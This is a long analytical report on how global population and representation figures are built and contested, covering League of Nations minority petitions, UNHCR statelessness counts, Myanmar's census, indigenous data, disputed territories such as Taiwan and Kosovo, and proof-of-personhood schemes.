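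The appeal could not proceed unless a League member sponsored it. The Netherlands, an ally of the Six Nations since the seventeenth century, was sympathetic until British diplomats mentioned Dutch colonies in the East Indies. Then Estonia, Ireland, Panama and Persia asked that the world court consider the case. History Beyond Borders' *Six Nations appeals to the League of Nations, 1922-31* documents the British response, which included telling Panama that the matter was domestic and that pursuing it would interfere in the British Empire. League officials also debated whether Persia's delegate could put the question on the agenda without formal notice from his government.

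Deskaheh, who had travelled on a passport issued by his own council, stayed in Geneva for over a year. The Secretariat refused to let him address the Assembly, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Levi General*, and he gave his speech to the people of the city instead, in a space the mayor provided.

Whom Deskaheh represented was also disputed. In 1921, when the council voted on who should go to England to present its case, he came third with 107 votes, behind rivals with 293 and 252. The council sent him anyway, because followers of the traditional Longhouse religion distrusted anyone else. The Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *Deskaheh (Levi General)* quotes Frederick Loft, a Mohawk chief, who told Canada's prime minister in 1922 that Deskaheh had no mandate from the people. But by 1923 Deskaheh's supporters controlled the council, and some moderates had joined them out of anger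 at the government.

In September 1924, the Canadian cabinet ordered that an elected council replace the hereditary one, without consulting the Six Nations. Few people voted in the election that October. Deskaheh lost his right to speak for the Six Nations and died the next year. When another chief, Jake Lewis, tried to revive the appeal in 1929, the Canadian government's local agent drafted a resolution for the new council that denied Lewis's authority. No League rule prevented Canada from changing who could speak for the people accusing it. In 2023, the present holder of the Deskaheh title said he would not address the UN until the Haudenosaunee were recognized as a government, according to Indigenous Watchdog.

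### Why the system collapsed

The states with minority obligations resented being singled out. Between 1922 and 1934, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland proposed general rules for all League members. States without such obligations replied that the treaties reflected special circumstances and that extending them would "create an artificial problem" elsewhere. The most the Assembly did was express the hope, in 1922, that these states would treat their own minorities at least as well as the treaties required. In 1933, Haiti proposed a convention on the rights of every person, whether in a minority or a majority, but the League took no action.

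In 1934, Poland announced that it would refuse all cooperation with international supervision of its minority treaty until a general system existed. More petitions came from Poland than from any other country, so its refusal removed a large part of the League's work. The number of petitions fell from 68 in 1933–34 to four in 1938–39, though minorities in Europe had no less reason to complain.

Poland reasonably argued that the system was unequal, since a German in Poland could petition the League and a German in Italy could not. But when Poland ended its cooperation, its own minorities lost protection and those in Italy gained none.

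Poland also complained, correctly, that other governments used petitions as propaganda, but it did the same. Chałupczak describes how the Polish foreign ministry supervised petitions from Poles in Germany to counter those from Germans in Poland. Polish diplomats drafted the Polish petitions and helped decide when to send them. Under the ministry's rules, a petition should not demand anything Poland was unwilling to grant its own German minority. After Poland and Germany signed a non-aggression declaration in January 1934, the Polish movement in Germany stopped pressing its case at the Council, as the ministry wished.

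Some critics go further and argue that the system served states that wanted to change the borders of 1919. According to Scheu, the legal scholar Peter Hilpold replies that this view misjudges Germany's role because it doesn't distinguish the years before 1933 from those after. Hilpold argues that in the late 1920s, under foreign minister Gustav Stresemann, Germany worked constructively for minority protection and persuaded other Council members that reform was necessary. Scheu adds that most kin states were cautious at first because they had minority obligations of their own. He also credits the League with bringing individuals into international supervision for the first time, if only marginally.

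The UN history is even more favorable, concluding that minorities' rights were generally respected. It notes that German parties sat in Czechoslovakia's government until April 1938. Its claim that minorities were not persecuted anywhere is harder to accept, since Scheu notes that the system failed to prevent some violent attacks on them. The history credits minorities' treatment mainly to liberal governments such as Czechoslovakia's and to pressure from the great powers, which still broadly agreed in the 1920s that minorities should have their rights. It considers the petitions useful for redressing particular wrongs and for reminding governments that others were watching.

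## Stateless and indigenous people missing from official statistics

A scheme that weights people by their numbers needs population figures, which the League of Nations did not need in order to protect minorities. Most of these figures come from governments, and they often leave out stateless people altogether. Indigenous people are usually included in the national total, but many governments do not record how many of them there are.

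### How UNHCR arrives at 4.5 million

UNHCR's *Global Trends* reported 4.5 million stateless people at the end of 2025, 3% more than a year earlier. To get this figure, UNHCR adds up numbers from 100 countries. Most come from governments, and some come from studies by UNHCR and its partners. The Global Alliance to End Statelessness' *Global Overview* notes that about half of all countries report nothing, including many with large stateless populations, and that some report only part of the stateless population they know about. Countries that report nothing add nothing to the total, so it is more of a minimum than a best guess.

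Chen, Nahmias and Steinmueller (2019), in *UNHCR Statistical Reporting on Statelessness*, examined the sources of the 78 national figures on stateless people that UNHCR used for 2018. Governments alone supplied 55, UNHCR helped to produce 13, and non-governmental organizations produced three. The database did not name a source for the other seven. Forty-one of the figures came from registration, nine from censuses and four from surveys. Many government registers list only stateless people who have residence permits, so they miss those without any papers. China, India, Indonesia and Nigeria did not report, although all four have suspected stateless populations and together they had 42% of the world's people.

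Trends in UNHCR's count of stateless people are hard to interpret. In 2025 the numbers rose in Bangladesh and Malaysia mainly because officials registered more people, some of whom had arrived years earlier. About seven in ten of the people in UNHCR's total live in Bangladesh, Côte d'Ivoire, Thailand or Myanmar. It is unclear how much this reflects where stateless people live and how much it reflects where someone has counted them.

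### Undetermined nationality and higher estimates

The 4.5 million also includes people of "undetermined nationality". UNHCR uses this term for people who have no proof of nationality and either have links to several states or live in a country whose authorities think they may have a claim to another nationality. Some may be citizens in law but unable to prove it, such as a woman from a border community whose parents never registered her birth.

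Half of the 78 national figures for 2018 included people of undetermined nationality, but Chen and colleagues found that countries used the label inconsistently. Some included people who were only at risk of statelessness, and most did not explain whom they meant.

UNHCR used to estimate that at least 10 million people were stateless worldwide, although the numbers it had collected came to only 3.9 million. Chen and colleagues, writing in UNHCR's own technical series, concede that the higher figure did not come from a robust or transparent method. UNHCR now publishes only the reported total, which is 4.5 million. Only about 659,000 people acquired a nationality or had one confirmed between 2014 and 2025, far too few to explain the drop from 10 million.

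When UNHCR was reporting 3.9 million stateless people, the Institute on Statelessness and Inclusion, a non-governmental organization, estimated at least 15 million. Part of the difference comes from stateless Palestinians and stateless refugees, most of whom UNHCR left out of its figure. UNRWA is responsible for about 6 million Palestinian refugees. Many of those in Jordan are citizens there, and whether the others are stateless depends partly on whether Palestine is a state that can give them a nationality. The number of Palestinian refugees also depends on how they are counted. In Lebanon, UNRWA reported 486,300 for 2024, when it counted all the refugees it had registered, but 228,300 for 2025, when it counted only those it found living there.

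People who are both refugees and stateless could also appear twice. About 1.6 million of the 4.5 million are displaced, most of them Rohingya, a mainly Muslim people from Myanmar whom its government does not generally accept as citizens. UNHCR includes them in its stateless figure but counts them only as displaced in its total of people it protects or assists. One UNHCR data note describes listing Rohingya refugees under both headings as an exception. Normally, then, a stateless Kurd from Syria who became a refugee in Germany would appear only among the refugees. This makes sense for planning aid, but using the stateless figure to decide how much weight stateless people should have would leave some of them out.

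### The 2023 recommendations

In 2023 the UN Statistical Commission, where governments agree on statistical methods, adopted the International Recommendations on Statelessness Statistics. An expert group of countries and international organizations, EGRISS, had drafted them. The recommendations set out two categories. The first is people whom the authorities where they live have formally recognized as stateless, individually or as a group. The second is people without a recognized nationality status, including stateless people no authority has recognized as such. Countries that cannot separate the two can report a combined figure, as UNHCR has done with its own two groups since 2004.

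The category of people without a recognized nationality status is wider than that of people of undetermined nationality, which covers only those with a real or supposed link to another state. Abandoned children whose parents nobody can trace may have no such link, and neither may some children whose mothers are citizens of a country where only fathers can pass on their nationality. These children may well be stateless, but the older definition covered them only if the authorities had recognized them as stateless.

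The recommendations let national authorities decide who is stateless, and a person's own statement is not enough to place them in the recognized category. A government that has deprived a minority of its nationality can therefore keep that minority out of the category by denying that it did so. Better questionnaires will still miss some people. EGRISS notes that some stateless people avoid declaring themselves even in anonymous surveys, and others do not know they are stateless.

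It is too early to say how much the recommendations have changed. UNHCR's *Update on statelessness, including the Global Alliance* (2026) reports that they influenced the latest UN census principles, which countries will use in the round around 2030. It also praises Uganda for giving six ethnic minorities their own codes in its 2024 census, which makes it easier to find people who may be stateless. The EU asylum agency's *Identifying statelessness in the asylum context* reports that Sweden promised in December 2025 to include displaced and stateless people in its national statistics.

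The International Statistical Institute mentions almost 40 countries that took action between 2020 and 2023, but this count seems to include action on EGRISS's earlier recommendations on refugees and internally displaced people. The number of countries in UNHCR's total rose from 78 for 2018 to 101 for 2024, then fell to 100. Most of the rise came before statistical offices could have made much use of the new recommendations. The Global Alliance's *Strengthening statelessness data* was still encouraging states to adopt them in 2026.

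### Myanmar's 2014 census

A government can also add people to its population count without asking them anything. In 2014 Myanmar held its first census since 1983, with support from the UN Population Fund. Its 41 questions included one on ethnicity, and the government had agreed to let people describe themselves as they wished. Buddhist groups in Rakhine State, where most Rohingya lived, threatened a boycott because they feared this would give the Rohingya official status.

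Just before the count began, the government announced that it would not register any household that called itself Rohingya. It would accept "Bengali", which implies that the Rohingya are immigrants from Bangladesh. Interviewers typically asked families about their ethnicity and left if they said "Rohingya". The Population Fund said it was deeply concerned.

Officials then estimated, mainly from household maps made before the census, how many people they had missed, and added that number to the total. They did the same for areas of Kachin and Kayin states that armed groups controlled.

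| Population in millions | Counted | Estimated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakhine State | 2.10 | 1.09 | 3.19 |
| Rest of Myanmar | 48.18 | 0.12 | 48.30 |
| Whole country | 50.28 | 1.21 | 51.49 |

The people added in Rakhine made up only about 2% of Myanmar's population but a third of the state's. The census figures on schooling, work and housing in Rakhine cover only the people who answered, so they leave out most of the state's Rohingya. The results on religion, published in 2016, are an exception because government statisticians assumed that everyone they had missed in Rakhine was Muslim. This raised the Muslim share of the national population from 2.3% to 4.3%. They were probably right about nearly all of these people, but they had assigned a religion to people nobody had interviewed, while the government still refused to record the ethnicity these people claimed.

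Adding the estimate was still better than leaving it out, which would have made the total too low by more than a million people and suited anyone who wanted to deny that the Rohingya lived there. But if a global body weighted states by population, the estimate would have added about 2% to the weight of a government that treated most of these people as foreigners. The next year, that government cancelled the temporary identity cards with which many Rohingya had voted in 2010, so they were counted in the population but could no longer vote. State B in the earlier example lost weight by leaving out its stateless residents, whereas Myanmar would have kept the weight of the people it excluded.

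Many people besides the Rohingya have since gone uncounted in Myanmar. When the military government held another census in 2024, during a civil war, it had to estimate more than a third of the population.

### Where the figure for indigenous peoples comes from

UN bodies usually put the number of indigenous people at about 476 million, or roughly 6% of the world's population. The figure comes from a report on Convention 169 that the ILO published in early 2020. The usual figure before then was 370 million, and population growth can explain only part of the difference. The ILO combined national censuses, surveys and other estimates, so its total depends heavily on whom each source counted as indigenous.

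About 335 million people, 70% of the total, live in Asia and the Pacific. That number is hard to reach without including India's Scheduled Tribes (104 million in the 2011 census) and China's officially recognized minorities (more than 100 million). Yet India's government has long maintained that all Indians are indigenous, and China's government has long maintained that China has no indigenous peoples. If the total includes both groups, more than 40% of it comes from lists that these two governments drew up for other purposes. The total is still useful as a rough guide to scale, but it would be a poor basis for allocating votes.

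Letting people identify themselves avoids this dependence on official lists but makes the numbers less stable. Brazil's census counted about 0.9 million indigenous people in 2010 and 1.7 million in 2022, partly because interviewers in 2022 asked more people directly whether they considered themselves indigenous. If seats or votes depended on such figures, a change to a questionnaire could nearly double a group's weight.

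The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the Human Rights Council, published the most recent UN study of these problems, *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025). One of the study's examples is Norway, which does not break down its statistics by ethnicity. The reasons include the difficulty of measuring ethnicity, privacy, and past misuse of such data. Researchers have collected information on ethnic background and language for particular studies, but the Sami, the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, neither own nor control it. The electoral roll of Norway's Sami parliament does not count all Sami either, since it lists only adults who have chosen to join.

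Cameroon may lack both population figures for its indigenous peoples and records of some indigenous individuals. Its latest census at the time of the study dated from 2005 and gave no figures by ethnic group. Many indigenous women also give birth in the forest, where registering a child is difficult.

Bangladesh, Kenya, Nepal and the Philippines break down their data by ethnicity, but the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples reports that the figures are often inaccurate because the people who collect them lack training or understanding. In the Philippines, the 2020 census counted just under 10 million indigenous people, while UN agencies had long used an estimate of 14 to 17 million. The Expert Mechanism also quotes a World Bank report that describes gaps and inconsistencies in the country's data as a major barrier to recognizing indigenous peoples there.

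Some governments have begun to collect more detailed data on indigenous identity. Kenya counted several indigenous peoples separately for the first time in 2019. In 2022 Argentina asked whether each member of a household identified as indigenous, then asked which people they belonged to and whether they spoke its language.

How much the missing figures matter depends on the weighting scheme. If states vote according to population, Norway's weight is the same whether or not anyone knows how many Norwegians are Sami. But a global body that wanted to give the Sami their own weight would need a figure that Norway does not have. It would have a similar problem if it only wanted to check whether a global opinion survey had included enough Sami to represent their views.

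### When being counted is dangerous

Censuses and registers have sometimes seriously harmed minorities. In October 1962 Syria held a one-day census in the province of Al-Hasakah and required Kurds to prove they had lived in the country since before 1945. An estimated 120,000 of them lost their nationality as a result, and many of their descendants inherited their statelessness. UNHCR reports that Syria annulled these measures only in January 2026 and had received about 9,000 applications for nationality by early June. During the Second World War, the German occupiers of the Netherlands used population registers that recorded religion to find Jews for deportation. Officials had collected that information in peacetime for ordinary administrative purposes.

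International organizations can create similar risks. In 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that UNHCR had collected personal data from Rohingya refugees and shared it with Bangladesh. According to the report, Bangladesh then gave Myanmar, the country they had fled, details of at least 830,000 people so that it could consider them for return. Many of the refugees interviewed said nobody had told them this would happen. UNHCR replied that it had explained how it would use the data and obtained their consent. Even if it had, refugees who need food and shelter can hardly refuse registration.

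The dangers are greatest when officials keep names and addresses. A body that only wanted to know the size of a people could use an anonymous sample survey and publish totals for large areas, which would make it harder to trace individuals or find their villages. Some risk would remain, because a hostile government might only need to know which district to attack. Estimates for small peoples would also be rather uncertain.

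But lists of names have also helped stateless people. Thailand had already registered many of its stateless residents, so they could benefit from the faster procedures it introduced in 2025. UNHCR (2026) reports that more than 120,000 have since obtained nationality or permanent residence. In Kenya, several stateless communities registered their own members and officials then checked the lists, which was an important step towards citizenship. An anonymous survey could not have done this, because governments grant nationality to individuals. Whether a list helps or harms people therefore depends largely on whether the government collecting the names, and those that succeed it, intend to include people or exclude them.

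Another option is to let peoples collect and keep their own data. Inuit organizations in Canada run every stage of a national Inuit health survey. The Indigenous Navigator, a set of tools for communities that want to monitor their own rights, lets each community decide whether to publish its results. The expert mechanism also cites Colombia, which sought indigenous peoples' consent for its 2018 census but still faced mistrust over how officials and others would use the answers. Letting peoples control their own data would probably reduce such mistrust, but it would make outside checks harder. If a people wanted weight in a global body based on its numbers but kept its records private, the other members would have to take its total on trust, as they already do for governments such as Myanmar's.

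## Disputed territories in world population counts

Most world datasets have one row per country, so their compilers have to decide which country each territory belongs to. When governments disagree about a territory, its people may get their own row, be counted under a government that claims it, or be left out.

### Who gets a row

Many population figures come from the UN's *World Population Prospects*, whose 2024 edition covers 237 countries and areas. The World Bank takes about two thirds of its national totals from it and the rest from national statistical offices (Suzuki, Serajuddin and Mahler, 2024, *Population Estimates and Projections for the World Bank*). Analysts often match datasets using ISO 3166, the International Organization for Standardization's list of country codes, in which France is FR or FRA.

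| Territory | UN population estimates | World Bank population data | ISO country code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Own row | No row, and not in China's | TW |
| Kosovo | Own row | Own row | None |
| Western Sahara | Own row | No row, and not in Morocco's | EH |
| Palestine | Own row | Own row, as "West Bank and Gaza" | PS |
| Crimea | In Ukraine's row | In Ukraine's row | None, part of Ukraine |
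| Somaliland | In Somalia's row | In Somalia's row | None, part of Somalia |
| Northern Cyprus | In Cyprus's row | In Cyprus's row | None, part of Cyprus |

Row names are often contested too. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024, Data Sources* (2024) lists "China, Taiwan Province of China" and "Kosovo (under UNSC res. 1244)". The resolution in Kosovo's label is the one that put it under UN administration in 1999. ISO's entry for Taiwan is "Taiwan (Province of China)".

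Footnotes in the United Nations' *Population, surface area and density* (2024), a yearbook table based on the same estimates, explain some of the choices. They read "Including Crimea" for Ukraine, "Including East Jerusalem" for Palestine and "Excluding Kosovo" for Serbia. The note for Cyprus reads "Refers to the whole country" and does not mention that Turkish Cypriot authorities, whom only Turkey recognizes, run the north. No footnote mentions Somaliland.

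Somaliland, a former British protectorate, declared independence from Somalia in 1991 and has its own currency, army and elections. Its government argues that it is restoring the independence it briefly had in 1960. Somalia, the African Union and nearly all governments regard it as Somali territory, though Israel recognized it as independent in December 2025. Estimates of its population vary widely, but it probably has between a fifth and a third of Somalia's total. If states were weighted by population, all those people would count toward the weight of the government in Mogadishu.

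Kosovo, by contrast, has a row in both datasets but no official code. It declared independence from Serbia in 2008, and by its own count more than 110 states have recognized it. Serbia still considers it a province and disputes the count, saying some states have withdrawn their recognition. Even with its own row, Kosovo's population figure may be inaccurate. The UN estimates that it had about 1.67 million people in 2025, while the Kosovo Agency of Statistics puts the resident population at 1,585,590 in 2024, about 5% lower.

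The yearbook lists 590,000 people in Western Sahara in 2024. Morocco has controlled most of the territory since Spain left in the 1970s and considers it Moroccan. The Polisario Front, an independence movement based in Algeria, proclaimed a republic in Western Sahara, and the African Union has admitted that republic as a member. The UN figure is for residents, so it includes many people who moved there from Morocco and leaves out the Sahrawi refugees who have lived in Algerian camps for decades. A global body that gave Western Sahara a weight of 590,000 would therefore not be giving that weight to the Sahrawi people.

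A different source can reverse these choices. *Countries with highest population*, a copy of a Wikipedia list that often uses national figures, includes Western Sahara in Morocco's total and excludes Crimea from Ukraine's. An analyst who took Ukraine's population from the UN and Russia's from the Russian statistical office would count everyone in Crimea twice.

A single organization may draw a country's borders differently for different purposes. In the World Bank's data, as Suzuki and colleagues explain, Ukraine's population includes Crimea but its economic output has excluded it since 2014, while Russia's output includes Crimea but its population does not. Morocco's output includes Western Sahara, but its population does not. The Bank uses separate, unpublished population figures to calculate output per person in these countries. Dividing Cyprus's published output by its published population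 gives a result more than a quarter too low, because the population includes the north and the output does not.

The choice also affects votes in the Council of the European Union, where Cyprus's population figure covers only the part of the island that the government controls. Including the north would raise Cyprus's weight by about 40%. Many Turkish Cypriots are EU citizens, but the figure leaves out those who live in the north.

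### How a missing code becomes a missing weight

Programmers usually import the ISO list of countries, so any place missing from that list is also missing from the menus of online forms. A woman in Pristina, Kosovo's capital, cannot choose Kosovo in a survey built this way. If she chooses Serbia, her answers count toward Serbia's average, and if she gives up, the survey doesn't include her at all.

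ISO has not assigned Kosovo a country code, so organizations that need one make up their own. The European Commission uses XK, one of the letter combinations ISO leaves free for users. The World Bank uses XKX, while the International Monetary Fund has used UVK. A program that matches the two institutions' data by these codes will lose Kosovo even though both include it. Natural Earth, a free set of maps used in many charts, has put -99 in the ISO field for Kosovo, Somaliland and northern Cyprus, so matching on that field without checking for this can treat the three as one place.

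Taiwan has a code but is sometimes not listed by name. Bhatia-Panthaki (2011), in *Data for Taiwan/Taipei from UN COMTRADE on WITS*, asked a World Bank user forum why Taiwan had disappeared from the UN trade figures on the Bank's website. The administrators replied that, following UN guidelines, they now published its data under an artificial code as "Other Asia, nes", meaning "not elsewhere specified". The label looks like a residual category, so an analyst could easily delete it. Rodríguez (2017), in *Other Asian Countries, nes*, kept finding the category in his results and had to ask which countries it contained.

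Researchers who combine survey samples also have to decide how much each one counts. The World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs, lists Taiwan separately under the code TWN, and the IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) catalogue entry shows 1,223 valid answers from there to a question in the latest wave. If a researcher calculates a world average by weighting each sample by population, using the World Bank's public database, the code TWN has no match there. These respondents therefore have no weight, and most statistical programs then leave them out, perhaps with only a short warning or none.

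Moving the Taiwanese respondents into China's sample causes a different error. China's sample in the same wave had 3,036 people, so respondents from Taiwan would make up 29% of the combined sample, although Taiwan has 1.6% of the combined population. Unless the researcher reweighted the combined sample, the figure for "China" would greatly overrepresent opinion in Taiwan, and neither Beijing nor Taipei would accept it as a measure of its own public's views.

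The problem is easy to fix once someone notices it. APEC, a forum of Asia-Pacific economies that includes Taiwan as "Chinese Taipei", uses World Bank population figures for its other members and adds Taiwan's from the island's own statistical office.

### What resolution 2758 decided

Taiwan's odd position in these lists goes back to a dispute over who represents China. The Republic of China (ROC) was a founding member of the UN. After losing a civil war to the Communists in 1949, its government moved to Taiwan but kept China's seat for another 22 years, while the new People's Republic of China (PRC) governed the mainland. On 25 October 1971, the General Assembly adopted resolution 2758 by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. The resolution recognized the PRC's representatives as "the only legitimate representatives of China" and expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", the ROC's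 president, from the UN and all related organizations.

The resolution does not mention Taiwan, and Beijing argues that it did not need to. In Beijing's view, there is one China, Taiwan has always been part of it, and Japan, which had ruled the island since 1895, returned it after the Second World War. Beijing therefore holds that the decision on who represented China also settled who represented Taiwan. It adds that the United States tried and failed in 1971 to keep a second seat for Taipei, and that UN officials have referred to Taiwan as a province of China ever since. The UN's legal office has advised that Taiwan has no separate status.

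Taipei replies that the Assembly's resolution settled only who holds China's seat, and did not place Taiwan under the PRC or authorize Beijing to speak for its people. The PRC has never governed Taiwan, whose people have elected their own president since 1996. The present government, led by the Democratic Progressive Party, says that the ROC and the PRC are not subordinate to each other. The main opposition party, the Kuomintang, agrees with Beijing that there is one China but interprets this as the ROC.

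About a dozen governments, including those of Paraguay and Eswatini, recognize the ROC. Many more, especially in Africa and Asia, endorse Beijing's claim to the island. The United States recognizes the PRC as China's only legal government but only "acknowledges" Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. It also says Beijing misuses the resolution to keep Taiwan out of international bodies. In 2024, the Australian Senate and the European Parliament, among others, passed motions rejecting Beijing's reading of the resolution.

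On sovereignty, the narrower reading seems stronger. The Assembly was deciding whose delegates to seat, and it has no general power to transfer territory. Taipei had also not asked the Assembly to treat the island as a separate country, since in 1971 it still claimed to be the government of all China. On representation, Beijing has the stronger argument in practice. The resolution removed Taipei's delegates without giving them another seat, and China can veto any application for a new one, so Taiwan's 23 million people can remain without a seat even if the resolution left the island's legal status open.

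### Observer at the World Health Assembly, then outside

The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), made an exception for Taiwan. Taipei had asked to attend since 1997, and its requests gained sympathy after the 2003 SARS epidemic killed dozens of people in Taiwan. Relations with Beijing improved after Taiwan elected a Kuomintang president, Ma Ying-jeou, in 2008. From 2009 to 2016, WHO's director-general invited "Chinese Taipei" each year as an observer, so its health minister could attend and speak but not vote.

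The invitation depended on Beijing's agreement and had to be renewed every year. Tsai Ing-wen of the Democratic Progressive Party won the January 2016 election and did not endorse the one-China formula that Ma had used with Beijing. That year's invitation arrived late and, unlike the earlier ones, cited resolution 2758. Taiwan has received none since and still had no place at the assembly in 2026. Governments friendly to Taipei regularly propose putting its participation on the agenda, and the assembly rejects these proposals.

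Beijing says that Taiwan's present government destroyed the political basis for the arrangement, and that Taiwan's health experts can still take part in technical meetings and receive WHO's alerts. Taipei replies that WHO refuses most of its requests to attend these meetings, and that viruses spread whether or not the political dispute is settled. WHO's secretariat says it can invite Taiwan only if member states clearly support this. The United States, Japan and several European governments favour Taiwan's participation as an observer, but they have not persuaded a majority of member states.

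Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly as an observer for eight years, so resolution 2758 does not by itself prevent it from taking part. But the arrangement gave Taiwan's people little protection, because they could lose the seat by electing a president whom Beijing disliked. Voters in member states face no such condition. Taiwan had neither an observer nor a vote when the assembly adopted a global agreement on pandemics in May 2025.

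### Taiwan's weight under three treatments

The United Nations estimates that the world had 8,162.0 million people in 2024, with 1,419.3 million in China and 23.2 million in Taiwan. The figure for China excludes Hong Kong and Macao, which have their own rows and are part of "everyone else" below.

| Treatment of Taiwan | Taiwan | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own row | 0.28% | 17.39% | 82.33% |
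| Counted in China | None of its own | 17.67% | 82.33% |
| Left out | None | 17.44% | 82.56% |

If each person counts once and Taiwan has its own row, its share is 23.2 million out of 8,162.0 million, or 0.28%. A global panel of 10,000 people would include about 28 from Taiwan. Counting Taiwan's people in China's row raises China's weight by 1.6%, which would rarely change a result. Leaving them out reduces the total to 8,138.8 million and slightly raises every other share, including China's. Small differences between sources hardly matter. The Asian Development Bank's *Key Indicators for Asia and the Pacific 2025* (2025) gives 23.4 million for 2024, which would make Taiwan's share 0.29%.

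Taiwan has much more at stake than these percentages suggest, because it has more people than about two thirds of UN members. If every state had one vote and Taiwan became the 194th member, its weight would be 0.52%, nearly twice its share of the world's population. Its weight would be zero under the other two treatments.

Beijing has counted Taiwan's people as part of China's population. The headline figure from its 2020 census, 1,411.8 million, covered only the mainland, but the government also published a total of 1,443.5 million that included Hong Kong, Macao and 23.6 million people in Taiwan. Chinese enumerators could not work in Taiwan, so the statisticians used Taiwan's published data. China also reserves seats for Taiwan in its national legislature. According to Wikipedia's *Taiwan Province, People's Republic of China*, most of the legislators who hold them are of Taiwanese descent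 but were born on the mainland and live there. People in Taiwan do not elect these legislators, so if a global body added Taiwan's population to China's weight, it would count them without giving them a say.

Giving Taiwan its own row in a population table would not by itself give it a say in a vote among governments. The members would also have to let a delegate from Taiwan cast the vote weighted by that population. In an opinion survey, a separate row is enough, because the respondents speak for themselves.

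### Why governments fight over a row

Statisticians say that listing a territory separately does not imply recognizing it as a state. The UN Population Division states that the names it uses imply no opinion on the legal status of any territory, and that "country" can also mean a territory or area. The World Bank uses "country" for any territory whose authorities report separate statistics. Guam, Guadeloupe and the Isle of Man all have rows in the UN's estimates but are not regarded as states. The Human Mortality Database, a research project, publishes a separate series for Taiwan but takes "no position" on Taiwan's status and says it only documents the history of the population living there.

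This is correct in law, since a demographer who gives a territory its own row does not thereby recognize it as a state. Separate rows also make statistical sense. Taiwan has its own birth and death registers, and merging them with China's would hide differences in ageing and life expectancy that researchers want to study, whatever they think about sovereignty.

But people who copy the list usually leave out the notice about legal status. PRB, an American population research organization, includes disputed territories in its online tool and calls every entry a country "for simplicity". A person choosing from a menu sees only the name. Governments that claim a territory fear that millions of people will get used to seeing it listed as a country, while the territory's own authorities fear that a label such as "Province of China" will get people used to seeing it as part of another state.

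Taiwan sued ISO in Switzerland in 2007 over the words "Province of China". ISO maintained that it followed the UN's names. In 2010, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court dismissed the case by three votes to two, holding that the dispute was political and did not belong in a civil court. ISO could thus attribute the label to the UN, where Taiwan had no seat from which to contest it.

Beijing has put pressure on companies over how they list territories it claims. In January 2018, the hotel chain Marriott sent customers a questionnaire that listed Taiwan, Tibet, Hong Kong and Macao as countries. The Shanghai authorities made it shut down its Chinese website and app for a week, and Marriott apologized. That spring, China's aviation regulator told dozens of foreign airlines to stop presenting Taiwan as a country. The White House called the demand "Orwellian nonsense", but most of the airlines changed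 their websites. Some American carriers avoided the issue by listing Taipei's airport without naming any country.

International organizations have reached similar compromises. Taiwan is "Taipei,China" at the Asian Development Bank and "Chinese Taipei" at APEC, and it belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "Separate Customs Territory". Taipei has protested against some of these names but has generally preferred participating under them to being excluded. Beijing tolerates the names because none implies that Taiwan is a state.

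For Kosovo, the practical benefits of a country code are more obvious than the symbolic ones. Without an ISO entry, it has no national internet domain, and some websites do not accept its residents' addresses. It also had no telephone code of its own until 2016, so people used numbers under the codes of Serbia, Monaco and Slovenia. It obtained +383 after an agreement with Serbia, which maintained that the code did not amount to recognition.

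## Identity documents and proof of personhood

A global body could avoid disputes over rows and country codes by consulting people directly and counting each of them once. It would then need what engineers call proof of personhood, a way to show that each participant is a real person who has not already enrolled. Without it, a few people can pretend to be many. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 US government consultation on internet rules that received nearly 18 million comments from bots. Those bots were crude compared with today's AI systems, which can also speak and appear on video.

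### People without papers

About one person in ten has no official proof of identity. According to eTrade for all, the World Bank's latest estimate is more than 800 million people, down from 850 million in 2021 and just over 1 billion in 2017. The World Bank uses surveys for adults and birth registration rates for children, and its latest data are from 2024.

In 2021, about half of the people without ID were children, and the vast majority lived in lower-income countries in Africa and South Asia, according to the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset 2021* (2024). Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026) notes that women are more likely than men to lack ID. If children still make up half the total, a consultation that required official documents would exclude about 400 million adults.

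Many people have no papers because nobody registered their birth. UNICEF (2024) found that 77% of children under five were registered, up from 75% in 2019. About 150 million were not, and Africanews (2024) reports that more than half of them live in sub-Saharan Africa. Over 50 million more were registered but had no birth certificate.

Most people without ID are probably citizens of the country they live in, since UNHCR's reported total of stateless people is less than 1% of the World Bank's figure for people without ID. A stateless person with a residence permit might pass a document check that a citizen without papers would fail.

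### Government documents

To enrol with a document, a person shows a passport, identity card or tax number. The organization running the scheme checks that it is genuine and records that someone has used it. Checking is easiest with modern passports, which have a chip containing the issuing government's digital signature. A photograph of a card is much weaker evidence, because AI can produce a convincing fake.

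The scheme relies on governments to give each person only one document of a given kind. This does not stop all duplicates, since people with two nationalities can hold two passports. A document that is hard to obtain, such as a passport, is better evidence of a distinct person than a library card, as Adler and colleagues note, but requiring one also shuts out more people.

Relying on documents brings states back into a scheme that is supposed to count persons. Someone has to decide which governments' documents to accept, and few countries accept a Somaliland passport. The international passport standard has a code for stateless people, but it helps only those who have a travel document from a government. A government could also withhold documents from a minority or issue extra ones to its supporters. Comparing enrolments with population estimates might expose the extra documents, but low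 enrolment in a minority could mean either that documents were withheld or that its members were not interested.

### Fingerprints and irises

Nearly everyone has fingerprints and irises, so a scheme based on biometrics (measurements of the body) can reach people without papers. The largest such scheme is India's Aadhaar, which has given 12-digit numbers to more than a billion residents. An operator records ten fingerprints, both irises and a photograph, and computers compare them with those of everyone already enrolled. A person whose biometrics match an existing record does not get a second number.

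This comparison becomes harder as a system grows. Suppose scans of two different people match by mistake once in a billion comparisons. With 18 million people enrolled, a newcomer has about a 2% chance of being wrongly matched to someone else. With a billion enrolled, the chance is 63%. Large systems therefore need to combine several measurements. Scans can also fail for people whose fingerprints have worn down from age or manual work. Adler and colleagues warn that accuracy may also differ between demographic groups.

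Residents of India do not have to be citizens to get an Aadhaar number, and the scheme let people without papers enrol if an approved "introducer" vouched for them. Of the roughly 835 million numbers issued by 2015, only about 219,000 went to people who enrolled this way, so almost everyone else already had some other document.

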